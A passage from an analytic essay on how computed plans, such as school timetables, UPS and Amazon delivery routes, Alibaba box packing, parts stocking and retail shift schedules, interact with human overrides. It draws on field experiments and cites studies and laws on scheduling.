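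The survey's bigger gap is that it covered elementary schools, while the main argument for the change was about teenagers. For evidence on teenagers, Sanganeria (2026), in *Do Later School Start Times Help California Students?*, describes a new working paper which finds that pupils slept more, reported better mental health and scored higher in mathematics and English after the state's law took effect. If those findings hold up, they support later start times in general, but they do not show that San Francisco's way of choosing its timetable was better than another. Some districts also found the law hard to follow. In the California School Boards Association's *Late Start Report 2024* (CSBA, 2024), districts describe trouble coordinating buses with elementary schools and a need for extra staff to look after pupils whose working parents dropped them off early.

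### How far the comparison goes

The comparison between Boston and San Francisco is only weak evidence that interactive optimisation succeeded where a single optimum had failed, because several other things changed along with the method. The researchers largely draw that conclusion, however. Delarue says the lesson of Boston was that letting people who know the district explore what is possible matters more than optimisation itself.

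San Francisco had to comply with a state law, so it couldn't keep all its old start times, and officials could blame the legislature for at least part of the disruption. The pandemic had also broken up families' routines. Parents who hadn't taken a child to school for a year had less of a routine to give up than parents in Boston, whose existing arrangements were working. San Francisco also depends less on buses, which gives it more freedom to choose start times for reasons other than bus scheduling. Parents for Public Schools of San Francisco's *Access at Risk* describes a later proposal to cut all general-education buses, which would have affected only around 2,000 pupils.

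San Francisco put all of its schools on a new timetable, whereas Boston's plan left about 15% unchanged. Judging by the share of schools affected, one would have expected more trouble in San Francisco, though the size of the changes may have differed. How much a change burdens people evidently depends on when it happens and whether they see a reason for it, and a penalty measured in minutes accounts for neither.

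The two projects also drew on different people. Boston asked parents and school staff about their preferences and values, and the district and researchers converted the answers into goals and weights. Parents protested once they saw an actual timetable. In San Francisco, officials explored the possible timetables. They knew about bus contracts, teachers' hours and neighbourhood politics, and could reject a timetable before any family saw it. That is an advantage, but Goodman proposed a different remedy for Boston, which was to let families themselves see how changing their own school's time would affect other schools' times.

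Parents are affected by a school timetable but don't operate it, so their feedback differs from a bus driver's. A driver can report that a route takes ten minutes longer than planned, and someone can check. A parent knows what a 7:15 start would do to her own household, which no official can look up. But like a driver who sees only her own route, she can't judge how that compares with the effects at other schools. A tool that shows her those effects might help. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) begins to test something similar, using language-model assistants that answer requests about a San Francisco timetable, though so far with simulated parents.

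## Delivery routes and warehouse packing: when workers depart from the computed plan

A delivery driver who dislikes a computed route can drive a different one, an option parents don't have with a school timetable. Specialists call an operator's decision to depart from the system's plan an *override*. A firm that records overrides gets evidence about its system every working day without having to hold meetings, but the evidence is ambiguous. If a driver skips the third stop and comes back later, the record of her route is the same whether she knows that a lorry blocks the loading bay until ten or has always done it that way.

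### UPS and the routes its drivers couldn't use

The American parcel company UPS now computes the order of stops for its 55,000 drivers in the United States, each of whom makes about 140 to 160 stops a day. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company developed this system. The writers all worked for UPS and were writing up an entry for an operational research prize, but they openly report that the first attempt failed.

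Since the 1970s, engineers had divided each depot's territory into small areas and put the streets of each area into a fixed order, called the *base route*. They designed it to keep travel time low, reach businesses early in the day and avoid congestion. It usually stayed in use for two years or more. Drivers followed it roughly, using their own judgement about what to skip or reorder each day. Loaders filled the vans in the same order, so the next parcel was usually within reach.

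The new program, ORION (On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), at first ignored the base route and looked for the cheapest order in which a driver could make every stop within the promised delivery times. It had to run very fast because drivers leave as soon as their vans are full, and UPS calculated that one wasted minute per driver per day would cost it $15 million a year.

The program saved money in laboratory tests. Before UPS asked its drivers to rely on it, a team of researchers, industrial engineers and delivery staff drove the computed routes in a car to see whether a driver could follow them. After several months of testing and improvements, the team concluded that drivers couldn't. UPS stopped the tests and gave the project 12 months to prove itself or close.

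Some problems arose because the objective omitted things that mattered to drivers and customers. Drivers had learned regular patterns that, for example, kept them away from a school as its pupils were leaving, but the computed order of stops changed unpredictably from day to day. Businesses that expected a morning delivery and an afternoon collection found both scheduled for the end of the day. Other problems came from incorrect parameters, as the map misplaced customers and gave wrong distances and travel times. Holland and colleagues also blame some of UPS's performance measures, which worked against the project's aims.

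One problem doesn't fit neatly into either group. The program didn't account for how loaders had filled the van, so drivers spent longer at each stop looking for parcels. The time at a stop depends on the order of the stops, but the model treated it as a fixed number. Someone timing the stops would have found that they took longer than planned, and might have corrected the number without discovering that the plan was causing the delay.

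### Putting consistency into the objective

UPS had been delivering parcels for about a century but had few written rules about what made a route good. To find out, the team spent months building routes by hand for a single round in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. Everyone agreed that routes needed some consistency, but nobody could define it precisely, and at one point the arguments stopped the work. The team eventually solved the problem by bringing back the base route as a reference point.

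The team used delivery records to work out a normal range of positions for each customer. Even a driver who follows the base route strictly may reach the same customer third on one day and tenth on another, because the other customers vary. The program may place a customer outside the range, but the plan then incurs a penalty. ORION minimises the sum of four costs:

total cost = travel + waiting + penalties for lateness + penalties for positions outside the range

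Travel here includes the driver's time and the mileage. In an invented example, a shop's normal range is positions 3 to 10, and each position outside it adds a penalty of 25 cents. A plan that serves the shop 30th incurs a $5 penalty, so the solver will choose it only if it saves more than $5 elsewhere. Planners can adjust the ranges, for instance before Christmas, when a heavily loaded van may need to stay close to the base route. The team also raised the travel cost between two stops if the drive between them meant turning left or zigzagging across a busy street, because both probably cause accidents.

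Consistency is itself a proxy for customers' expectations, the arrangement of parcels in the van and the driver's familiarity with the streets, none of which it measures. It works because loaders, drivers and customers had already organised their days around the base route. But the objective also penalises routes that correct mistakes in the base route. UPS planners reduced this problem by studying ORION's routes and revising the base routes accordingly, which produced further savings.

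Some of the old habits were mistakes. In October 2007 the team took UPS's vice-president of industrial engineering on a simulated delivery round with the revised program. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether the company had spent years telling drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it. Holland and colleagues report that ORION's daily adjustments to the base route are better on average than the drivers' own. On one round, the program saved 30 miles, largely by sending the driver to each of two neighbourhoods once instead of twice.

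A better objective wasn't enough to make ORION work. When UPS tried the system on all the routes of a depot in York, Pennsylvania, in 2008, the overall result didn't improve until the team had corrected the company's data and maps and trained the staff. UPS bought a commercial map and corrected it using GPS records of where drivers had parked and delivered. The company first estimated that preparing a route would take 17 person-days, much of it spent on the map, and later cut this to six.

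ORION cost about $295 million to build and deploy, and UPS put its savings by the end of 2015 at $320 million. The company expected it to save 100 million miles and $300–400 million a year once every American driver was using it. A group that reported to the chief financial officer and had no stake in the project verified the estimates. The mileage and dollar estimates are also consistent with each other. The mileage saving is about 7 miles per driver per working day. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Levis values one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year, which gives roughly $360 million, within the expected range. But the figures all come from UPS, which tracked each depot before, during and after the change. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between depots chosen at random.

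Holland and colleagues acknowledge that "Some drivers can do better than ORION", partly because the data are imperfect and partly because the program misses things a person would easily notice. According to Transport Topics, UPS still encouraged drivers to use their own judgement. It is harder to assess how much the drivers themselves gain. INFORMS (2016) describes a video from the prize presentation in which one driver says that ORION lets him concentrate on safety and customers, and that he now makes 115 to 118 stops in the time he used to need for 110. UPS counts the extra stops as a saving, but he also has to walk to five to eight more doors, and ORION's objective doesn't include that effort, only his time.

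### Amazon's competition to imitate good drivers

UPS staff took months to work out by hand what made a route usable. In 2021 Amazon and MIT held the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition to see whether a program could learn this from the routes drivers had taken. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) describe the competition and their entry, which won the top prize of $100,000.

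Amazon gave its drivers computed routes, but the drivers often departed from them. The company said this was because drivers know things its models leave out, such as which roads are difficult, where they can park and which stops they can serve together. It therefore asked contest entrants to predict the order of stops an experienced driver would choose, rather than to find the shortest route.

Competitors received 6,112 routes from 17 American depots, with an average of 148 stops each. For every route they got the travel times between all pairs of stops, the promised delivery times, the package sizes and the order in which the driver made the deliveries. Amazon had rated 2,718 of the routes high quality, 3,292 medium and 102 low, without disclosing why. The organisers tested each entry on 3,072 routes that the competitors hadn't seen. The scoring formula multiplied two measures of how much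 a proposed order of stops differed from the driver's, so a perfect copy scored 0 and lower scores were better.

Cook and colleagues developed their method on 1,107 high-rated routes on which the driver had delivered every package. The drivers spent 12.9% (about 23 minutes) longer travelling than the shortest possible routes would have taken. Cook and colleagues attribute the gap to considerations that travel time doesn't capture, and looked for rules that would make short routes more like the drivers' own.

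Amazon labels each small group of neighbouring stops as a zone. The first rule, to finish each zone before starting the next, came from a map of one route. The driver had followed this pattern, while the shortest route went in and out of the same zones. For a new route, the program also finds the past route from the same depot that shares the most zones with it, and copies parts of that route's zone order.

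The other rules came from the zone labels, which look like A-2.1D. On one route the driver went through zones 2.1D, 2.2D and 2.3D, then crossed to 2.3C and came back through 2.2C and 2.1C, much as one mows a lawn. The program adds a penalty whenever a route breaks this pattern. While searching, it accepts a change only if it shortens the route without increasing the penalties.

| How the program ordered the stops | Score on the 1,107 routes |
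|---|---|
| At random | 0.915 |
| Shortest travel time | 0.070 |
| Shortest, finishing each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| Also copying zone order from a similar past route | about 0.032 |
| Also following the patterns in the zone labels | 0.020 |
| Shortest, given the driver's actual zone order | 0.005 |

The last row shows how much of the score depends on the driver's zone order. It isn't a possible entry, since nobody knows that order in advance. In the competition, the winning program scored 0.0248, well ahead of the runners-up at 0.0353 and 0.0391.

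It is less clear whether the program learned what Amazon said its drivers knew. Knowledge about parking or a difficult junction concerns particular stops and streets, and the data contained too few repeat visits to the same places for Cook and colleagues to extract rules at that level. Their rules apply to zones, which Amazon defined. Cook and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much their program reproduces the drivers' choices and how much it reproduces Amazon's own planning, because the company didn't release the routes it had originally given the drivers. Part of the winning score may come from reproducing what Amazon's existing software already did.

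### What copying leaves in

The competition's score was also a proxy objective, because it rewarded resemblance to highly rated drivers rather than good delivery. The two differed on delivery times. Some packages had a target time, and the drivers' routes missed 647 of those targets. A program that kept zones together but ignored the targets missed at most 695. Adding a penalty for lateness eliminated the misses with hardly any effect on the score. But when Cook and colleagues added the same penalty to their full set of rules, the score worsened from about 0.020 to 0.021 because the drivers the program had to imitate were sometimes late, so they left the penalty out.

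The difficulty applies to any attempt to infer an objective from behaviour, which specialists call *inverse optimisation*. Suppose a driver regularly avoids a left turn by taking a route two minutes longer than the shortest one. If she knows both routes and is free to choose, avoiding the turn must be worth at least two minutes to her, and a program can add a corresponding penalty for the turn to the objective. But she might make the same choice because she has never noticed the shorter route, or because a supervisor told her years ago to go that way. The program would then add a penalty that doesn't reflect her preferences and apply it to every driver who uses the system.

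A model that copies people's decisions can outperform them. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* studies a retailer that sells to other businesses and lets its salespeople set prices. The paper describes models that estimate how each salesperson's profit margins depended on factors such as material cost, order size and the client. The models learn from the prices people chose, regardless of whether those prices were profitable. Even so, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* reports that such a model usually led to higher profits than the salesperson, although human judgement did better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

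A model of this kind applies a person's usual rule every time, so it removes the variation caused by tiredness or haste, but it can't correct the rule if the person is consistently wrong. This also explains the exceptions, since unusual cases require the person to go beyond the usual rule. A salesperson's erratic days average out over many orders, but if every driver learned a route from the same base route, the fault they share remains however many drivers are in the data.

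### Packers who chose a larger box

In the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, a program designed to fill each box as fully as possible tells workers which box to use for an order and how to arrange the items in it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the program's instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's summary of the study, about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer.

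Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure. In an *information deviation*, the worker knows something the program doesn't and has a better solution. For example, she might see that an item is bulkier than its listed size. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instructions exactly. The items may fit in the small box the program chose, but only if she turns and stacks them in an intricate arrangement.

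The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers would probably move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested this by randomly assigning orders to the new program or to Alibaba's original one. Workers switched the targeted packages to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new program, compared with 29.5% under the original. The average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Olin Business School at Washington University in St. Louis reported that the method could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

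An awkward set of items takes longer to pack and also makes a worker more likely to switch boxes, so the 50% figure doesn't establish that switching causes the delay. Random assignment meant that the experiment compared similar orders under the two programs, so the 4.5% reduction is an effect of the new instructions.

That reduction is also larger than expected from fewer switches alone. If every switch added 50% to the packing time, cutting the switch rate from 29.5% to 23.8% would save about 2.5%. This calculation is rough, since the 50% figure covers all packages, not just the targeted ones, but it suggests that the new instructions were also easier for the workers who followed them. If so, at least some of the workers who had rejected the smaller boxes were reacting to a real omission in the original program, which minimised wasted space in the box but ignored the time and effort needed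 to fill it.

The new program may have increased spending on cardboard and van space. Even under the original program, workers didn't switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. If the new program prescribes larger boxes for all of them, it uses larger boxes for many packages that workers would have packed in the smaller one. The right balance depends on how much a larger box costs compared with a few seconds of a packer's time. A prediction that a worker will switch doesn't measure those costs, and it would be equally accurate if she switched purely out of habit.

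### Merchants whose overrides cost money

The best evidence that operators' corrections can do harm comes from an American car-parts retailer. Its merchants, who decide which products the shops stock, received a tool that flagged products that sold poorly for removal. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the tool forecast demand for each part in each shop from data such as local car registrations, the weather and the product's sales history. The merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept those products on the shelves.

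The retailer wanted to know whether the merchants were right. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month experiment, covering more than 30,000 products, in which the merchants' overrides were followed in some shops and ignored in others that the researchers chose at random. The shops where overrides were ignored show what would have happened without them. Ordinary sales records can show that a part a merchant kept on the shelf sold twice, but not what the shop would have earned from something else in that space.

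The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profits by more than 23% for products new to the market but lowered them for established and declining products. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are established or declining.

The merchants did better with new products because they had information that the tool lacked. A new part has no sales history for a forecast to use. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the original manufacturers. These manufacturers also supply the retailer, so they know which parts are starting to fail before the retailer sells many of them. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers exchange this kind of information all the time. The tool has a long record for a part that has been selling for ten years, so a merchant's recollections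 add much less.

The experiment used profit to evaluate the overrides, so it tested whether merchants could predict profit better than the tool, not whether profit over 12 months was the right objective. Suppose a merchant kept a slow-selling part because garages stop using a shop that doesn't stock everything. If those garages would have taken two years to leave, her decision would look like a mistake in the experiment. This is probably a minor objection for a retailer, whose broader goal is close to long-run profit. It would matter more in a hospital or a school district, where overrides that protected patients or pupils could look like mistakes if the experiment measured only cost.

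### Correcting the forecast and leaving the decision alone

In a later experiment, merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast before it went into the stock-control program, instead of rejecting the program's decision afterwards. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found that these adjustments increased profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with running the program without human intervention (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025).

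New products can't easily account for this gain. In an appendix, Kesavan and colleagues list 17,476 products from 96 suppliers, only 521 (3%) of which were in their growth phase. If all products earned equal profits, even a 23% gain on the new ones would add less than 1% to the total. Merchants therefore probably also improved the results for established products, where their overrides had lost money in the earlier experiment.

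The results may differ because the two kinds of intervention require different knowledge. A merchant who vetoes a removal has to judge whether the part deserves the shelf space more than any other part the shop could stock. A merchant who changes a forecast only estimates how many she will sell, and the program compares the products. This fits the car-parts result, in which merchants had useful information about individual products but made worse stocking decisions overall. But the experiments tested different tasks, so the difference may have other causes.

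Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily mean higher profits. An error of five units matters much more for an expensive part that sells out than for a cheap one with plenty in stock. A firm that judged its merchants by forecast accuracy would be using a second proxy objective to evaluate the first.

Other field studies also find that the value of human intervention depends on the case. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied prices that people had proposed in place of an algorithm's. Their first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and blocked some of the human prices that were predicted to do badly. Blocking them helped on average, which suggests that a firm can sometimes predict which overrides to distrust. The result doesn't mean that the firm should have blocked all human prices, since the experiment included only those that already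 looked poor.

In an experiment outside logistics, removing managers' discretion clearly made performance worse. Peru's environmental enforcement agency randomly gave its analysts lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report that the algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Separately, suggesting a completion date for a case raised that share by about 4 points. The agency could therefore get much of the benefit of a computed plan by suggesting dates and letting managers keep assigning cases.

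### Working out what an override means

When store managers change a computed shift plan or doctors disregard a risk score, the firm sees what they did but has to infer why, just as it does with drivers and packers.

The firm can start by scoring the operator's plan with the system's own objective, after correcting any facts she disputes. If her plan scores better, the objective needn't change, because either the data were wrong or the solver missed a better plan. If it scores worse, the difference shows how much worse the override is by the firm's own measure. A driver who takes a detour that costs $3 is either acting as if something outside the model were worth at least $3 or making a mistake. The calculation doesn't distinguish the two, but the firm can use it to find the overrides that are expensive enough to investigate.

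Workers can often explain why they departed from the plan, and a good explanation implies something the firm can check. If a driver says that she can't park near a shop at noon, GPS records should show vans stopping further away at noon than at nine. At UPS, a user who was puzzled by a route could press a key to send the data and a question to the researchers, who analysed the case and replied. Holland and colleagues report that these messages helped the researchers improve the algorithm and find errors in the data. The researchers could also use the system to tell a user when the computed route was right.

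The pattern of overrides can also help distinguish useful information from bias. Merchants who intervene mainly on new products, where the tool has little history, are probably adding information. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on data from a large retailer, finds that managers improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but could make them worse when they faced pressure from interested parties or had misaligned incentives. Overrides that track a manager's bonus more closely than conditions in the shop are therefore suspect. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who constantly put off orders when the system recommended them and rushed to place orders when it didn't. New information about demand could justify either decision on a particular day, but persistently doing the opposite of the advice looks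 more like bias.

Agreement among operators is less informative than it seems. If 20 drivers avoid the same street, the street may have a problem, or the same instructor may have trained all 20. A new driver or one from another depot can help distinguish these explanations, because she hasn't learned the local custom.

The objective may need to change even when workers override the plan for convenience. A packer who takes a larger box to avoid a fiddly job saves herself effort, which matters even if the firm doesn't pay for it directly. The firm may decide that saving cardboard matters more, but it should consider her effort when it decides. Otherwise the objective gives her effort no weight, just as one that counts only buses ignores pupils' time.

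When the reasons for overrides remain unclear, a firm can test them by following some at random and ignoring others, as the car-parts retailer did. The test needs many similar decisions and an outcome that the firm can measure within a reasonable time. It also has to measure the things that operators say the objective omits, or it will count anything given up for them as a loss. It is suitable only when a wrong decision does little harm. A retailer can risk removing a brake pad from a shelf that should have kept it, but UPS couldn't reasonably order a random half of its drivers to make a left turn that they had reported as dangerous, so someone has to go and look at the junction instead.

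## Shift scheduling in shops: labour cost as the target

In shops and cafés, software computes the shift schedule, and most of the people who work those shifts can't override it. A store manager can edit the schedule, usually within a budget of hours that head office has set. Sales assistants and baristas fit sleep, childcare and any second job around the shifts they are given.

### From a sales forecast to a set of shifts

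*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a large chain usually builds a schedule. The finance department starts with the store's sales or customer traffic in the same week of the previous year and adjusts for trends and the weather. A formula converts the expected sales into hours of labour. The software gives those hours to full-time staff first, then divides the rest among part-timers according to when they say they can work. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the store needs, so the software spreads a small number of hours across many people.

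Kronos' *About Forecasting*, the documentation for a scheduling product, describes how to forecast the number of employees each job needs in every 15-minute interval of the day. Choosing the shifts is then an optimisation problem. In a simple version, c_j is the wage cost of a possible shift j, such as 10:00 to 15:00, and x_j is the number of people who work it. The solver minimises the sum of c_j × x_j over all possible shifts, while keeping at least the forecast number of people at work in each interval. Commercial programs add other constraints, such as each worker's availability and maximum hours.

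Head office can also control labour cost before the scheduling software runs. At the clothing chain Gap, head office set each store's weekly hours largely from the sales forecast, and the software scheduled shifts to fill those hours. One manager told Williams and colleagues that when a store exceeded its hours, an email went to the whole district with the store highlighted in red.

### A day that fits the forecast exactly

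Suppose a shop is open from 10:00 to 20:00, pays $15 an hour and expects to be busy at lunchtime and after work. Two possible schedules would meet the expected demand.

| Time | Staff needed | Tight schedule | Steady schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–12:00 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12:00–14:00 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14:00–17:00 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 17:00–19:00 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 19:00–20:00 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Paid hours | 28 | 28 | 34 |
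| Wages | $420 | $420 | $510 |

Under both schedules, two people work from 10:00 to 15:00 and two from 15:00 to 20:00. The schedules differ in how the other two people cover the busy periods. In the steady schedule, they work from 12:00 to 19:00 and earn $105 each. In the tight one, they work from 12:00 to 14:00, leave for three unpaid hours, and return from 17:00 to 19:00, earning $60 each. The solver chooses the tight schedule because it costs $90 less. Replacing those two people with four who each travel to work for a two-hour shift and earn $30 would score the same, since the total wages are the same.

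Suppose that on Wednesday the forecast for Friday evening drops from four staff to three. Solving the problem again removes one two-hour spell and saves the shop $30. The worker loses half her pay for the day and may already have paid a childminder. The solver compares Friday's schedule with Friday's forecast and gives no weight to the schedule she saw on Monday, just as Boston's start-time plan gave none to a school's existing hours. It can also have the same person close on Friday night and open on Saturday morning at no extra cost to the shop, unless someone has added a minimum rest period as a constraint.

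The tight schedule has no slack between 14:00 and 17:00. If a delivery arrives at 15:00, someone has to leave the shop floor to unpack it, and customers wait. The steady schedule has two extra people at that time, but in an objective that counts only wages, they only add to the cost. If the shop keeps half of each extra dollar of sales after paying for the goods, the steady schedule pays for itself once it brings in another $180 a day in sales. The solver can't make that comparison, because the forecast assumes that staffing doesn't affect sales.

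A labour-cost target also leaves out the effects on workers. In a 2016 national survey analysed by Williams and colleagues, 80% of hourly workers said their weekly hours fluctuated, on average by 38% of their usual hours, and 28% had three days' notice or less. The sociologists Schneider and Harknett used Facebook to find and survey employees of 80 large retailers. According to Equitable Growth's *New research shows links between the quality of U.S. retail workers’ schedules*, they estimated a 65% chance of psychological distress among workers who had had a shift cancelled and 45% among otherwise similar workers who hadn't. They also found a link with sleep. These are associations, and stores that cancel shifts may be worse places to work in other ways.

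### Starbucks in 2014

The best-known case is that of Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old single mother who earned $9 an hour as a Starbucks barista in San Diego. Kantor's New York Times article *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014) followed her attempts to arrange her life around her shifts. *How Software Turns Low-Wage Work Into Constant Chaos* (Mother Jones, 2014) quotes Kantor's finding that Navarro rarely knew her schedule more than three days before the working week began, and then had to work out who would look after her son. Some of her shifts ran late into the night and were followed by another at 4:00 the next morning.

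Starbucks responded almost at once, promising to post hours a week ahead and to make its scheduling software more flexible, Hill reported in *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm* (2014). But Kantor's article had pointed to the pressure on managers to keep staffing costs low as well as to the software, according to Fast Casual's *Single mom's scheduling woes prompts Starbucks to reassess policies, procedures* (2014).

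A year later, the Center for Popular Democracy's *The Grind* (2015), based on a national survey of Starbucks workers, concluded that the company was not keeping its commitment to predictable schedules because minimising stores' labour costs still took precedence. The survey is a poor guide to how common the problems were, since the Center campaigns for scheduling reform and workers with complaints may have been keener to answer. But the report's explanation is plausible. Posting hours a week ahead adds a constraint without changing the objective, so a manager under pressure to cut costs still has a reason to change shifts after posting them.

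Pillar (2015), the editor of a retail technology magazine, blamed Starbucks for mismanaging the controls in its Kronos software and wrote that Kantor had not given Kronos a chance to tell its side. He may well be right about the controls. A program can enforce ten hours' rest between shifts if someone sets it to, and in that case the employer chose to leave the constraint out. But it is unclear why an employer whose target was labour cost would have used the controls.

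### The experiment at Gap

Employers had a straightforward reason not to use them, which was the belief that steadier schedules would cost money. Gap let Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and their colleagues test this belief. After a trial in three San Francisco stores, it began requiring two weeks' notice of schedules at all its American stores in October 2015, and abolished on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they started. The experiment then tested five further practices:

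- Managers tried to use the same start and end times for shifts on different days.
- They tried to give each person the same shifts from week to week.
- They offered a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week, without a firm guarantee.
- Staff could swap shifts through a phone app without involving the manager, who could also post extra shifts there.
- Gap paid for extra staff at times when the researchers' analysis showed that a store was losing sales for lack of them.

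The experiment ran in 28 stores in and around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Managers agreed to take part before they knew which group their store would join. The researchers randomly assigned 25 stores, and the three trial stores continued the new practices, so 19 stores used them and nine did not. All 28 stores kept the two weeks' notice and the ban on on-call shifts, so the experiment can't measure the effects of those two policies.

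Managers only partly adopted the practices. The chance that two of a worker's scheduled shifts started in the same hour was 34% in weeks with the practices and 29% in weeks without them. After posting, the start or end of 41% of shifts moved by at least 15 minutes in weeks with the practices, compared with 46% in weeks without them. The consistency of working days hardly changed. Managers put only 77 people in the core group, although those people's average hours rose from 21 to 26 a week. Other part-timers gained no hours, and about half of all part-timers still wanted more.

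Workers noticed some improvement. In the final survey, 75% of workers in stores that used the practices said they had a say in which days they worked, compared with 66% in other stores. According to the Aspen Institute, sleep quality improved by 6–8% on average.

The effect on sales was large for such small changes. Williams and colleagues first reported that median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. The later journal paper, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, estimates that sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, so sales per hour rose by 5.1%. These estimates compare all the stores in each group, whether or not their managers adopted the practices. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* gives a second estimate of the productivity gain, 16.4%, which adjusts for how fully stores complied. The 5.1%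 figure is safer because the higher one requires the stronger assumption that the experiment affected productivity only through the practices the researchers measured.

Extra staffing could explain some of the gain, since 13 of the 19 stores received it. Williams and colleagues put its cost at $31,200 and the stores' additional revenue at $2.9 million over 35 weeks. At an assumed wage of $11 an hour, $31,200 would buy about 2,800 hours. At the average sales rate of $125 per hour of labour, those hours would have brought in about $355,000, or 12% of the $2.9 million. Each extra hour would have had to bring in over $1,000 to account for all of it. Gap still had to pay for the clothes, and the researchers had no good estimate of the time managers spent on the changes. But even a third of the additional revenue would be far more than the cost of the extra staff.

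### How a cheaper schedule can lose sales

Fisher, a business professor quoted by Williams and colleagues, observes that a retailer can easily measure its payroll but not its staff's effect on revenue. The sales gains at Gap came from customers already in the stores. More of them bought something, and those who did spent more.

Regular shifts probably helped because workers got to know the job. Someone who worked every Tuesday knew which promotion ran on Tuesdays and which signs to put up. Managers also said that staff arrived on time more often when they could take the same bus each day. Experienced staff were less likely to leave, although overall turnover didn't change. Shops lose sales when a garment is in the building but nobody can find it, which is more likely if the staff are new or have no time to put stock back.

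A forecast based on last year's sales can hide these losses. Suppose a store could sell $100,000 of clothes in week 20, but has too few experienced staff and sells $95,000. The next year's forecast starts from $95,000, and the schedule includes just enough staff hours for that amount. If the store sells $95,000 again, the forecast looks accurate and the missing $5,000 goes unrecorded. The staffing decision influenced both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing them, which is normally a good check on a model's parameters, doesn't reveal the loss.

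Much of the instability at Gap had other causes. Store managers blamed changes that headquarters made after schedules were posted. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another spent 70 hours preparing for a visit by senior managers that never took place. Promotions moved from one day to another, which meant new signs and different shifts each time. A better objective wouldn't prevent these problems; that requires accurate shipping data and a headquarters that considers the extra work for stores before it changes a date.

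The results come from one clothing retailer, in two metropolitan areas, with managers who volunteered. The comparison group was small, at nine stores. The experiment tested all five practices together, so nobody knows which of them mattered. The researchers' funders included Gap and the Center for Popular Democracy, which had different interests in the outcome. Gap was cautious about the findings. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the company had not committed to stable scheduling, and Gap reduced the required notice from two weeks to ten days when the study ended.

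### What managers know when they edit a schedule

Gap's software produced schedules as before during the experiment, and managers usually had to override part or all of them to follow the new practices, so the experiment is also evidence about overrides. In the car-parts experiment, merchants judged individual products, and their vetoes lowered profits. Gap's managers changed schedules in one agreed direction, to add a consideration the software lacked, and sales rose. This doesn't show that their ordinary edits were good, since managers in the comparison stores could edit schedules too.

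Managers had good reasons for some of those edits. The software treated workers as interchangeable, whereas a manager knew who was quick at the till and who could answer customers' questions. It also had no simple way to copy a schedule from one week to the next, so a manager who wanted to repeat a good schedule had to override the new one by hand. Headquarters didn't usually record the time this took. One manager said scheduling took three or four hours before shifts were stable and an hour and a half afterwards.

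Some people at headquarters attributed managers' complaints to "emotional scheduling", an idea that software vendors promoted. They were treating disagreement with a computed plan as irrational, a habit Pidd described. Williams and colleagues argue that the managers had different information, and say they heard less about emotional scheduling by the end of the study.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that edits can help. Kwon's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, includes a study with Raman and Tamayo of how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding a tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. But productivity is the firm's measure, and an edit that raises sales per hour may be good or bad for the person whose shift is moved.

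Managers' edits can also shorten the notice workers get. Kwon and Raman, in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, studied seven retailers that use the same scheduling tool, which usually produces schedules three to four weeks ahead. They measured notice from the last change to each shift. Before Los Angeles introduced its scheduling law, typical notice there was about 11 days (a geometric mean, calculated from their averages). Late changes by managers had therefore removed much of the notice the software allowed, though some may have been favours to workers who wanted a day off. The tool didn't learn from these edits, so a manager could move the same person off the same shift every week without changing what the tool assigned next.

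### Laws that put a price on late changes

Several American cities and states have imposed rules on schedules from outside. By 2018 the cities included San Francisco, Seattle and New York, and Oregon had a state law. Los Angeles followed in April 2023, with fines from that September, and similar rules took effect in 2025 in the parts of Los Angeles County outside its cities. As Kwon and Raman describe it, the Los Angeles city law covers retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide. Its main requirements are:

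- The employer must give workers their schedules at least 14 days before the work period starts.
- If it later moves a shift or adds more than 15 minutes, it owes the worker an extra hour's pay.
- If it cuts at least 15 minutes, it owes half pay for the lost time.
- It can't schedule shifts less than ten hours apart unless the worker agrees in writing, and must then pay time and a half for the second shift.
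- It must offer extra hours to existing staff before hiring anyone new.

The employer owes nothing extra when a worker asks for the change or volunteers to cover for an absent colleague.

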